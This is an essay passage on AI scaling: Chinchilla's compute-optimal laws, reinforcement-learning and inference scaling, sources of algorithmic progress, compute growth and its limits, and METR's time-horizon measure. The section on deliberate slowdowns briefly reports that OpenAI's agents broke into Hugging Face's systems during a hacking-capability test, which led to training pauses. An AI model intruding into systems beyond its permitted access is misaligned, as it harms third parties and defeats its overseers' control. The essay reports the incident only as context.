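Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that the large language models of the time were too big for the amount of data they were trained on. They trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. In one experiment they fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and trained models of different sizes at each budget. The lowest loss came from a medium-sized model, because a smaller one has too little capacity and a larger one uses up the budget on too few tokens.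 As budgets grew, the best model size and the best amount of data rose in equal proportion.

Kaplan and colleagues went wrong partly because they used the same learning-rate schedule, which sets how fast the parameters change during training, for both long and short runs. This made the short runs perform worse than they could have. Most of their models were also very small.

To test their result, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as an existing model, Gopher. That compute was nearly 200 times the largest of the nine budgets, so the test checked whether their result held far beyond those budgets. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and was trained on over four times as much text. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge, more than seven points above Gopher.

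They summarised their results in a formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss a perfect model would still have, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from having a model of limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training it on limited data. Together, A/N^a and B/D^b are the reducible loss. A, B, a and b are constants that the researchers estimate from the training runs.

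Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, checked the estimates by reading 240 data points off the colours in a published chart. The original fit was wrong, because the fitting program had stopped too early and the paper had rounded the results. Its margins of error were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. The corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. With these, the formula shows why Chinchilla won:

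| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Loss from limited size (A/N^a) | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Loss from limited data (B/D^b) | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Total reducible loss | 0.182 | 0.157 |

Gopher's size was an advantage, but it lost more by reading too little.

The formula also shows how much compute further improvement requires. Training compute, C, is about 6 × N × D, and if developers always split it optimally between N and D, the reducible loss is proportional to C^(−ab/(a+b)). The original fit had a = 0.3392 and b = 0.2849, so ab/(a+b) is 0.155, and halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.155), or about 88, times as much compute. In the corrected fit, ab/(a+b) is 0.178, and halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times as much.

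### How far to trust the curves

The correction supports the main finding of Hoffmann and colleagues. Their original constants implied that the best model would be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, although they had trained Chinchilla on 20. The corrected constants imply about 20. But a modest change in the exponents nearly halved the estimated compute needed for a given improvement, so we should expect errors at least that large when extending the curve a long way.

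Later work has found other problems. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports systematic biases in the popular method of fitting a parabola to the losses at each compute budget. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with a newer one. On one restricted set of training runs, the Chinchilla formula's error on the most distant predictions was about six times the newer formula's, but with the full set the two did about equally well.

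Long extrapolations would be easier to trust if a theory explained the curves. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) offer what they call the first theory to predict the exponents for language models from the properties of real text, when data is the limiting factor. The theory uses measurements of how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance, and how much easier the next token becomes to predict as a model sees more of the preceding text. Its predictions closely matched the results of models trained on two collections of text. This is encouraging because it suggests that the exponents come from language itself, but tests on two modest collections are far from a guarantee that the curves will hold over the next thousandfold increase in scale.

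### Diminishing returns and practical gains

Using 49 times as much compute to halve the reducible part of the loss looks inefficient. Starting from Chinchilla, it would take about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, somewhat more than the published estimate for GPT-4, and would lower the total loss only from 1.97 to 1.90.

Developers could afford this because their budgets were also multiplying. Epoch AI measured growth in training compute of 3.6-fold a year, and at that rate a 49-fold increase takes about three years. Under a power law, progress slows if spending rises by a fixed amount each year, but is fairly steady if spending rises by a fixed factor. Steady progress therefore requires exponential growth in compute, which has physical and financial limits.

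The small change in total loss also matters more than it seems, because loss is an average over tokens and small differences build up over a passage. Over 100 tokens, a model with a loss of 1.90 assigns the real text about 2,500 times the probability that a model with a loss of 1.97 does. Most tokens are also easy to predict. A small model can already predict that "States" often follows "United", so a better model has to improve mainly on the hard cases. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gives the example of a detective novel that ends with the detective naming the culprit. To predict that name reliably, a model has to follow the plot and weigh the clues.

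This argument explains why lower loss could require understanding, but we can't use it to predict which abilities a model will have at a given loss. The culprit's name is one token in a long book, and a model can cut its average loss by learning more about football scores instead. Some skills that would matter in a transformative system, such as handling an experiment that goes wrong in a new way, may appear in text too rarely to affect the average.

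### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In 2022 Jason Wei, then at Google, and colleagues described many "emergent" abilities, which they defined as those absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. Arithmetic in GPT-3 is an example. The version with 13 billion parameters added two-digit numbers correctly about half the time and three-digit numbers less than 10% of the time. The full model got almost all of the two-digit sums right and about 80% of the three-digit ones. If important abilities arrive like this, nobody can predict them from the performance of smaller models.

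Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps often come from how researchers score the tests. Suppose an answer has five digits and the model gets no credit unless all five are right. A model that gets each digit right 50% of the time will get the whole answer right about 3% of the time. At 80% per digit the score is 33%, and at 95% it is 77%. Steady improvement on each digit can therefore look like a sudden jump in the score. When the three researchers gave partial credit or used larger tests that could detect rare successes, many of the jumps disappeared.

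Test scores have a similar shape more generally. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, modelled the scores of 179 AI models on 38 tests by assuming that a score follows an S-shaped curve, σ(s(M − T)), where M is the model's capability, T is the test's difficulty and s sets the curve's steepness. If s is 1 and M rises steadily from 4 below T to 4 above it, in steps of 2, the score goes from 2% to 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. Anyone who looked only at this test would see scores near zero, then a surge, then a plateau. Sceptics can also be misled, since a model that scores zero on a hard test may be much closer to passing it than an earlier model that also scored zero.

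Even so, the harsh score is often the one that matters in practice. An engineer, for example, needs every digit of a bridge calculation to be right. Some later experiments found tests on which models performed at chance until their loss fell below a threshold, even when researchers used smoother scores. However, OpenAI said in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, and its success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth. These results suggest that overall improvement is predictable, but that the date when a model becomes reliable at a particular job is much less so.

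### Scaling reinforcement learning

The experiments described so far concern pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. From about 2024, developers put much more compute into reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, often writing thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers, and a program checks the result. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat the choices that led to correct answers.

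The change came amid doubts about pre-training. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes late-2024 headlines that scaling was dead, and widespread disappointment with GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI released in February 2025. The disappointment doesn't show that the scaling laws failed, because they predict a model's error on text, not how impressed its users will be. According to *RL environments and RL for science*, from the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built its next flagship models, up to the GPT-5 series, on the same pre-trained base as GPT-4o, and got 18 months of gains from later training alone. If so, those models kept improving without any increase in pre-training compute.

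Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, ran the first large systematic study of this kind of scaling. It used over 400,000 GPU-hours, each an hour's work by one AI chip. Most of the runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, and the researchers measured how often it solved 1,000 problems that they had held back. They fitted this curve:

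R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^k)

R is the share of attempts that succeed, R₀ is the share at the start, and R_max is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, C_mid is the amount that produces half of the possible gain, and k sets how steep the curve is. If k is 1, using ten times C_mid yields 91% of the possible gain, and the next tenfold increase adds only 8 percentage points.

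The curve, fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run, correctly predicted performance over the next 50,000. Different methods had different performance ceilings. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write longer answers and using larger batches of problems each slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. A bigger model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

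Each run levels off, but researchers can raise the level by changing something else, so a ceiling in one experiment is weak evidence of a ceiling for the approach. The predictions are much less impressive than those for pre-training, because they reach only twice as far as the data and concern new problems of the same kind as the training problems. Khatri and colleagues do not settle how well the skill carries over to different work. In their runs with smaller batches, scores on outside tests stalled while scores on the held-back problems were still rising.

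*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that most runs stop well before the plateau, and that a straight line on a logarithmic scale fits them about as well as the S-shaped curve. Both formulas were reliable up to twice the compute in mathematics, but less so in coding and planning. Because only the S-shaped curve has a plateau, the data can't show how far away the plateau is.

### Thinking for longer, and what it costs

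Developers can also use more compute when a model is answering. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it published charts showing that the model's score in a mathematics competition rose steadily with the logarithm of its thinking time.

A simpler way to use inference compute is to have the model attempt the same problem many times. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem, 100 independent attempts give it a 63% chance of at least one success. Over a whole set of problems, the gains come more slowly, because the easy problems are solved within a few attempts and each attempt at the remaining ones has a tiny chance of success. Repeated attempts help only if there is a way to recognise the right answer, which is straightforward for a computer program with good tests and very hard for a business strategy.

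Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks progress takes much more compute with these methods. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, he separates the compute used to teach a model to reason better (reinforcement learning) from the compute that lets it reason for longer (inference). Using OpenAI's published test results, he estimates that matching the improvement from 100 times as much inference compute would typically take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute.

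Developers managed their first increases in reinforcement learning compute because they started from almost none. Khatri and colleagues report that for one of its first reasoning models, DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used only 3.75% as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training. From that base, a 10,000-fold increase would take 375 times as much compute as the pre-training. Ord concludes that most future gains from this approach will have to come from longer reasoning, which developers have to pay for every time somebody uses the model.

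Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* gives a good reason to expect reinforcement learning to be inefficient. In pre-training, a model gets feedback on every token it predicts, whereas in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens and then learn only whether the final answer was right.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* agrees that longer thinking is often the cheaper choice for problems a model can already solve. But it points out that the cost of a given level of capability falls quickly, so a system that is too expensive to use this year may soon be cheap. It also considers Ord's data limited, and notes that reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems it could not have solved before with any amount of thinking.

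The last point seems the most important for transformative AI, because Ord's exchange rate applies only where both kinds of spending work. His argument is still serious for the next few years. Karnofsky's definition includes systems that do most jobs at roughly human cost, and a system that costs a hundred times a worker's wages for the same work would not qualify until its cost fell.

### How much of the progress came from scale

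Most scaling experiments hold the method fixed, but developers have constantly changed their methods. Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress by working out how much of the improvement came from more compute and attributing the rest to better methods. Economists estimate technological progress in a similar way, from the growth that capital and labour don't explain.

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) put the improvement at about threefold a year. In 2025, Ho and colleagues combined scores from many tests and estimated sixfold a year, with a range of 2 to 50 across families of models. Anson Ho, who led both studies, then reviewed the literature in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He guessed tenfold a year once reinforcement learning is included, again with a range of 2 to 50. He also took seriously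 a criticism by the researcher Parker Whitfill, who argued that the true rate could be as little as a ninth of the 2024 estimate because that study assumed that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* considers three estimates of the rate of progress, all three- or fourfold a year. Their agreement is largely a coincidence, because two concern the cost of training a model and the third concerns the cost of running it.

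High estimates of efficiency gains are also hard to reconcile with the changes developers made. Ho points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 have fairly similar designs, but they came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain each year would imply a millionfold gain between them.

The 2024 study had implied a 22,000-fold algorithmic improvement between 2012 and 2023. To find where the gains came from, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed recent improvements from a small modern Transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the changes had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and together they had reduced it by less than a factor of ten.

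They then compared Transformers with LSTMs, the kind of network that most language researchers used before 2017. Here the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. They found that the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. If that trend continued to the compute budgets of 2023, switching from LSTMs to Transformers would alone reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 350. Following Hoffmann and colleagues' advice on data would reduce it by a further factor of 3.7, and all the other improvements together by 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a total reduction of about 3,400-fold, or 2.1-fold a year.

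This would mean that much of what looks like a steady stream of inventions was one invention that became more valuable as budgets grew. But the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, and the figure for 2023 comes from extending the curves across several orders of magnitude. The 2024 study looked for changes in the slope of the scaling curves and found them negligible, but it relied on published results from many different models, and such data are poorly suited to detecting these changes.

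*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but suggests another reason for it. Developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were scaling up and wanted such methods. If compute had stopped growing, they might have found more methods that help small models. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it. If it is right, the evidence is less discouraging for a future in which chips or electricity run short.

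Better data may explain much of the rest. In a 2025 post, *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge argues that better data accounts for most of the apparent improvement in algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by pairing each year's published methods from 2019 to 2025 with each year's public text datasets and training models on every combination. At 10^19 FLOP, replacing 2019 data with 2025 data improved efficiency 12-fold, while replacing 2019 methods with 2025 methods improved it 3.7-fold. Together, data and methods improved efficiency by only about 1.6-fold a year.

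Their models were also very small, and small models probably benefit most from careful selection of text. Patel and Han also warn against concluding that work on model design hardly mattered. Much of it let developers train at sizes where earlier methods would have become unstable or run out of memory. Efficiency figures measured on small models don't include that benefit.

Scaling alone has therefore not produced the progress to date. Nobody could have built today's systems by giving an LSTM from 2012 more chips and unfiltered web pages. But better methods would have achieved much less without the extra compute, so dividing the credit into percentages is somewhat artificial.

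This matters for forecasts that multiply growth in compute by algorithmic progress, as the corrected version of Davidson's model does. The usual reasoning implies that algorithms would keep adding the same yearly gain even if compute stopped growing. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of that gain would stop too, and a shortage of chips or power would weaken forecasts of transformative AI within a few years more than it seems to.

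### Whether present methods are enough

Some of the people who did most to create modern AI doubt that scaling it up will lead to human-level systems. Sutskever, whose work helped start the scaling era, said in late 2025 that the field was returning to an age of research, now with very large computers, after an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what AI can do, mainly because models generalise much worse than people. As a result, they do very well on tests but make strange mistakes in ordinary use.

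Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, goes further and regards large language models as the wrong route to human-level intelligence. He thinks a system needs an internal model of the physical world that it can use to plan, and that text is too poor a source for one. He has also argued that errors accumulate when a model writes one token at a time. If each token had an independent 1% chance of ruining the answer, an answer of 1,000 tokens would almost never be right. This argument looks weaker than it once did, because models that reason at length can notice and correct mistakes, so the errors aren't independent. His point about the physical world is harder to dismiss, because most of the scaling experiments test models on text, mathematics and code.

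Sutton has said that language models depend too heavily on what humans have written, and that a system should learn from the results of its own actions. This may surprise people who cite his essay in favour of language models.

The scaling experiments can't refute these objections. Scaling curves predict loss, so they can't be used to predict skills that the loss doesn't measure, and models still learn less efficiently than children. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, doubts that this gap has narrowed much and suggests that developers have mostly used broader and better data instead.

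Such systems could still arrive within a lifetime, even if building them takes new ideas. Sutskever guessed that a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away, and even his longest estimate falls in the 2040s.

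## How fast computing power has grown and what could stop it

Sutskever's age of research would still run on very large computers, and nearly every forecast of transformative AI assumes that developers will keep getting larger ones. As of November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives four growth rates:

- The compute that goes into training frontier language models, meaning the largest of their time, has grown 5-fold a year since 2020.
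- The cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold a year.
- AI chips have delivered 1.49 times as much performance per dollar each year since 2023.
- The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

The first three rates are consistent with each other. The compute in a training run equals the money spent on it multiplied by the compute each dollar buys, and 3.5 × 1.49 is about 5.2. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for about three-quarters of the growth and better chips for the rest.

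### How the estimates work

Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute if they know what hardware its developer used and for how long. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model for 72 days on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip can perform about 10^15 FLOP/s, so at full speed all 16,000 would have performed about 10^26 FLOP in that time. The usual estimate for the model is 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which implies that the chips averaged 40% of their top speed. The formula 6 × N × D, with N = 405 billion parameters and D = 15 trillion tokens, gives almost the same answer, about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

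Epoch AI estimated the trend by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of compute for models that were among the ten largest when they came out. The compute used for language models grew especially fast until about 2020, when it caught up with that of the largest AI systems of other kinds. From then until May 2024 it grew about fivefold a year, although the data were consistent with anything from 3.1 to 7.3 times a year. A later estimate narrows the range to between 4 and 6. The rate also depends on which models are included, and for all notable AI models since 2010 it was only 4.1.

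Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020, and training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 in July 2025. Training compute grew about 4.3-fold a year between those two models, which is towards the bottom of the range. Grok 4 is still Epoch AI's largest known training run. Nobody has published estimates for the leading closed models of 2026, so the trend since mid-2025 is largely an extrapolation. The trend may not hold for every developer, since SemiAnalysis's account of OpenAI implies that its pre-training compute did not grow for about 18 months.

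The cost figure is the least certain of the four. Epoch AI had earlier estimated costs by spreading the price of the chips over their useful life, charging each training run for its share, and adding electricity. For 45 frontier models, this gave growth of 2.4-fold a year, well below the newer figure of 3.5. Multiplying 2.4 by 1.49 gives only 3.6, so the close fit between the first three rates is partly luck.

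Epoch AI measured chip performance per dollar by dividing the combined performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation. The measure accounts for arithmetic precision, so a chip doesn't look better just because it uses less precise numbers. The 90% range for growth in performance per dollar is 36% to 66% a year. Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

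Three years is a short period to project decades from, but a longer comparison gives a similar result. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 from 2016, which also works out at roughly 49% a year. Both figures use the peak speeds on specification sheets, which real training runs don't reach.

### Four limits on a larger training run

In 2024, Epoch AI studied whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030, which would take the largest run to about 2 × 10^29 FLOP. That is 10,000 times GPT-4, about the same step as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The study estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow:

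| Constraint | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power at sites across the United States | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip manufacturing | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency (unavoidable delays) | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

*Power.* With cooling and other equipment, each H100 needs about 1,700 watts, so the Llama 3.1 run needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be 5,000 times larger. The study projected that chips would become four times as energy-efficient, that arithmetic with shorter numbers would double that gain, and that runs would last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts. That is just over 1% of average US electricity generation, but no industrial site has used so much. The study estimated that a single site could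 get 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, so the developer would probably have to split the run between several sites.

Power stations are affordable. The study estimated that by 2030 the equipment to power the chips would cost about 40% as much as the chips, and companies can build gas and solar plants in under two years. But new transmission lines take about ten years, and new power plants in the US were waiting an average of five years for a grid connection.

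The run would need almost 20 million H100 chips or their equivalent. If one developer got a fifth of the world's supply, manufacturers would have to make about 100 million. According to the study, making the processors would probably be less difficult than two later steps: producing high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly enough to keep it busy, and advanced packaging, which joins the memory and the processor into one unit.

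*Data.* The indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text once duplicates are removed. By Hoffmann and colleagues' rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 25 trillion parameters, which would take 7.5 × 10^28 FLOP (6 × N × D). A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would therefore need more text than the web holds. Images and video might add the equivalent of another 400 trillion tokens, though nobody knows how much a model would learn about reasoning from them. These figures exclude synthetic data, which AI systems generate themselves.

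Latency limits how many training steps fit into a run of several months. A network learns from text in batches and has to finish adjusting its parameters after one batch before it starts the next. Within each batch, the calculation passes through the layers in order, and the chips have to exchange results at every layer. Adding chips can't remove these delays. Larger batches reduce the number of steps needed, but beyond a certain size they teach the network little more. Latency therefore limits the size of a run, but only at 15 times the target or more.

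The study concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. Power was the most likely limit, followed by chips. The study didn't cover whether anyone would pay for such a run. If available power were at the bottom of the estimated range, the largest run would be about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, still 40 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

### What has happened since

Developers have built large sites quickly despite the grid's long delays. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. In November 2026 the largest known data centre was Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). It had the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s. Running for 100 days at the 40% efficiency of the Llama run, it could perform about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, ten times as much as was used to train Grok 4.

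According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power at one site doubled every seven months after August 2024. The sites under construction suggest somewhat slower growth. Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, which implies a doubling about every 11 months. At that pace, a single site would reach 20 million in early 2030, enough for 2 × 10^29 FLOP. The study's conclusion therefore still looks reasonable, especially since developers can also combine sites.

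The study correctly predicted what would limit chip production. A later analysis in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found that packaging and high-bandwidth memory, not the processors, held back production in 2025. Supply stayed tight in 2026, and the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30%, partly because of demand from customers, who need the same chips to run finished models.

Text for training is also getting scarcer. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, commissioned by Google DeepMind, reports that training datasets had been growing 2.7-fold a year. Starting from 15 trillion tokens in 2024, datasets growing at that rate would use up the indexed web in about three and a half years. The report forecasts a shortage of high-quality human writing, but not one that stops progress before 2030, because developers can use compute to generate synthetic data through reinforcement learning, at least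 where a program can check the answers.

### Why the growth has to slow

Training compute has been growing fivefold a year, while the supply of new computing power has been growing only 2.5-fold. Developers can make up the difference by training for longer or by using a larger share of the world's chips, but neither can go on for long. A developer that trained one model for several years would finish with outdated methods, and according to the 2024 study, runs of more than a year are unlikely. *AI in 2030* estimated that a single frontier run used about 2.5% of the world's installed capacity while it was running. If that share doubled every year, one run would need every AI chip in the world in just over five years.

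The world's supply of AI chips also limits how fast whole companies can grow. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power had been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's total tripled in 2025. If both companies kept outgrowing the total at that rate, they would have about 80% of it within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the supply.

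Speeding up growth in the supply of computing power would take an extraordinary amount of money. In You's forecast, spending on AI chips and data centres approaches $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. For supply to grow fourfold a year while chips improve 1.49-fold, spending would have to rise about 2.7-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion, it would exceed world output in under five years. You concludes that such growth could last only if AI itself greatly accelerated the economy.

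Growth may slow well before it reaches that point. In 2025, Epoch AI argued that larger projects take longer to pay off:

| Investment in compute | What the developer has to do | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | 6 months |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Build a very large data centre and a power plant | 2 to 3 years |
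| $300 billion | Pay for a new chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

On this estimate, each tenfold increase adds about a year to the wait. Investors who don't know whether a thousandfold increase would pay off will prefer to fund a tenfold increase, see what it earns and then decide about the next one. They can decide less often when each step takes longer. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing equipment in 2025, and that amount was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but longer waits would push this back to about 2035.

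The argument is persuasive, but spending figures don't yet show the slowdown. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's spending on compute was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. Growth in chip sales may have slowed since 2024, but the signs are slight, aren't statistically significant and may only reflect buyers waiting for Nvidia's next generation. The estimated waits can also be shortened. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, and a company can apply for permits before it has raised the money.

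Investors' patience may matter more than construction times. By June 2026, five large technology companies were on course to spend more on buildings and equipment in the third quarter than their businesses would bring in, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. They would have to cover the difference by borrowing, raising money from investors or using up savings. Lenders may well agree while AI revenue is growing quickly, but they could stop after one bad year.

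### How much a slowdown would delay things

Going from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP to 2 × 10^29 FLOP is a 400-fold increase. If training compute grows fivefold a year, this takes about 3.7 years. If spending on the largest training run stopped growing and better chips were the only source of growth, compute would grow by a factor of 1.49 a year, and the same increase would take about 15 years.

Even this is somewhat optimistic, because chips have become cheaper faster than they have become more energy-efficient. The 2024 study estimated that energy efficiency improved 1.28-fold a year. With a fixed budget, electricity would gradually become the main cost, and growth would fall towards that lower rate.

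The table shows when the largest training run would reach two sizes at different growth rates, starting from Grok 4 in mid-2025. The larger size, 10^32 FLOP, is the baseline of the Direct Approach forecast that Hammond used.

| What sets the pace | Growth per year | 2 × 10^29 FLOP | 10^32 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trend since 2020 | 5-fold | 2029 | 2033 |
| The supply of new chips | 2.5-fold | 2032 | 2038 |
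| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49-fold | 2040 | 2056 |
| Chip energy efficiency | 1.28-fold | 2050 | 2075 |

A mixture of fast and slower growth is more realistic. If the fast trend lasted until 2029 and only chip performance per dollar improved after that, the largest training run would reach 10^32 FLOP in about 2045.

All of these dates fall before the 2080s, so an end to growth in spending would not by itself put transformative AI beyond a lifetime. It would count much more against forecasts of transformative AI in the next few years. A tenfold increase in compute takes about 17 months when compute grows fivefold a year, but almost six years when it grows 1.49-fold a year. If each tenfold increase had the same chance of producing transformative AI, the chance in any one year would fall to about a quarter of its earlier level. So if transformative AI hasn't arrived by the time spending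 levels off, the wait could be long.

Nobody knows whether either size would be enough. *AI in 2030* says it is unclear how much more scaling AGI would require, or whether it would also need major new methods. Barnett and Besiroglu's upper bound of 10^32 FLOP holds only if a model able to imitate expert writing could also do expert work.

The slower rows also depend on chips improving for decades. Physics allows a great deal of improvement in principle. An H100 uses about 7 × 10^-13 joules per FLOP, more than 200 million times the minimum that Landauer's principle sets for erasing one bit. But a single FLOP involves many bits, and real transistors need far more than the minimum energy to work reliably, so present kinds of chip can achieve only a small part of that improvement. If chips stopped improving and spending stopped growing, the largest training run would stay the same size, and further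 progress would have to come from elsewhere.

Further growth could come from better use of existing hardware. Google's TPU v6e delivers over twice as much performance per dollar as the average AI chip sold at the end of 2025, largely because Google pays close to the manufacturing cost, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's profit margin. Stronger competition could therefore make computing cheaper without any new physics, but this gain would come only once. Epoch AI also found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

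The other source is better algorithms. If they kept lowering the compute needed for a given result threefold a year, effective compute would still grow about 4.5-fold a year with flat spending. That is probably too hopeful, because Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest that much algorithmic progress depends on growing compute, and researchers with fewer chips can test fewer ideas. But if spending levelled off rather than stopped, companies buying a trillion dollars' worth of chips a year would still add to their stock for years, and each year's chips would be better than the last. They would have plenty of computing power for experiments even if no single training run used a record amount.

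### Slowing down on purpose

Developers and governments can also choose to slow down, and in 2026 some developers did. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that the company then paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release for two weeks, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models again, and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

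Pauses of this length barely affect the trend. At fivefold annual growth, compute increases by about 6% in two weeks. Chip factories and construction crews also keep working during a pause, so a developer may have more computing power when it resumes than when it stopped. A pause can still delay a particular model by months, which matters to anyone who expects transformative AI by 2028.

A slowdown would threaten the claim that transformative AI is plausible within a lifetime only if it lasted for decades and covered every leading developer. Such a slowdown would get harder to maintain as computing became cheaper. *AI in 2030* estimated that the equipment for a training run of roughly 2 × 10^29 FLOP would cost about $200 billion, which only a few companies and governments could pay. If computing power per dollar grew 1.49-fold a year for 15 more years, equivalent equipment would cost about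 $500 million, and a slowdown would need the cooperation of far more organisations.

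## What AI systems can do: tests and records of real work

More computing power supports the case for transformative AI only if it produces systems that can do more. Researchers can check this by giving AI systems standard tests, or by recording how well they do work that people need done. In 2026 both kinds of evidence showed fast improvement, but AI systems did far better on the tests than on real work.

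### How METR's time horizon works

It is hard to tell from most test scores how useful an AI system is. A model that gets 70% on an exam might or might not be able to do a morning's work. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, instead rates AI systems by how long the tasks they can complete take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced this measure, called the 50% time horizon. It is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

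METR's current set has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Each has clear instructions and a result that a program can check. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as fast as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which stops one very slow attempt from dominating. If a task has no reliable human times, researchers estimate its length.

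Next, an AI agent, meaning a model connected to tools such as a command line, tries each task several times and passes or fails. METR fits this curve to the results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is always shorter than h, often by a lot. On METR's earlier set of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These figures imply that β is about 0.58. At that value, success falls gradually as tasks get longer, and the model would still complete about one in five tasks that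 take a person 52 hours.

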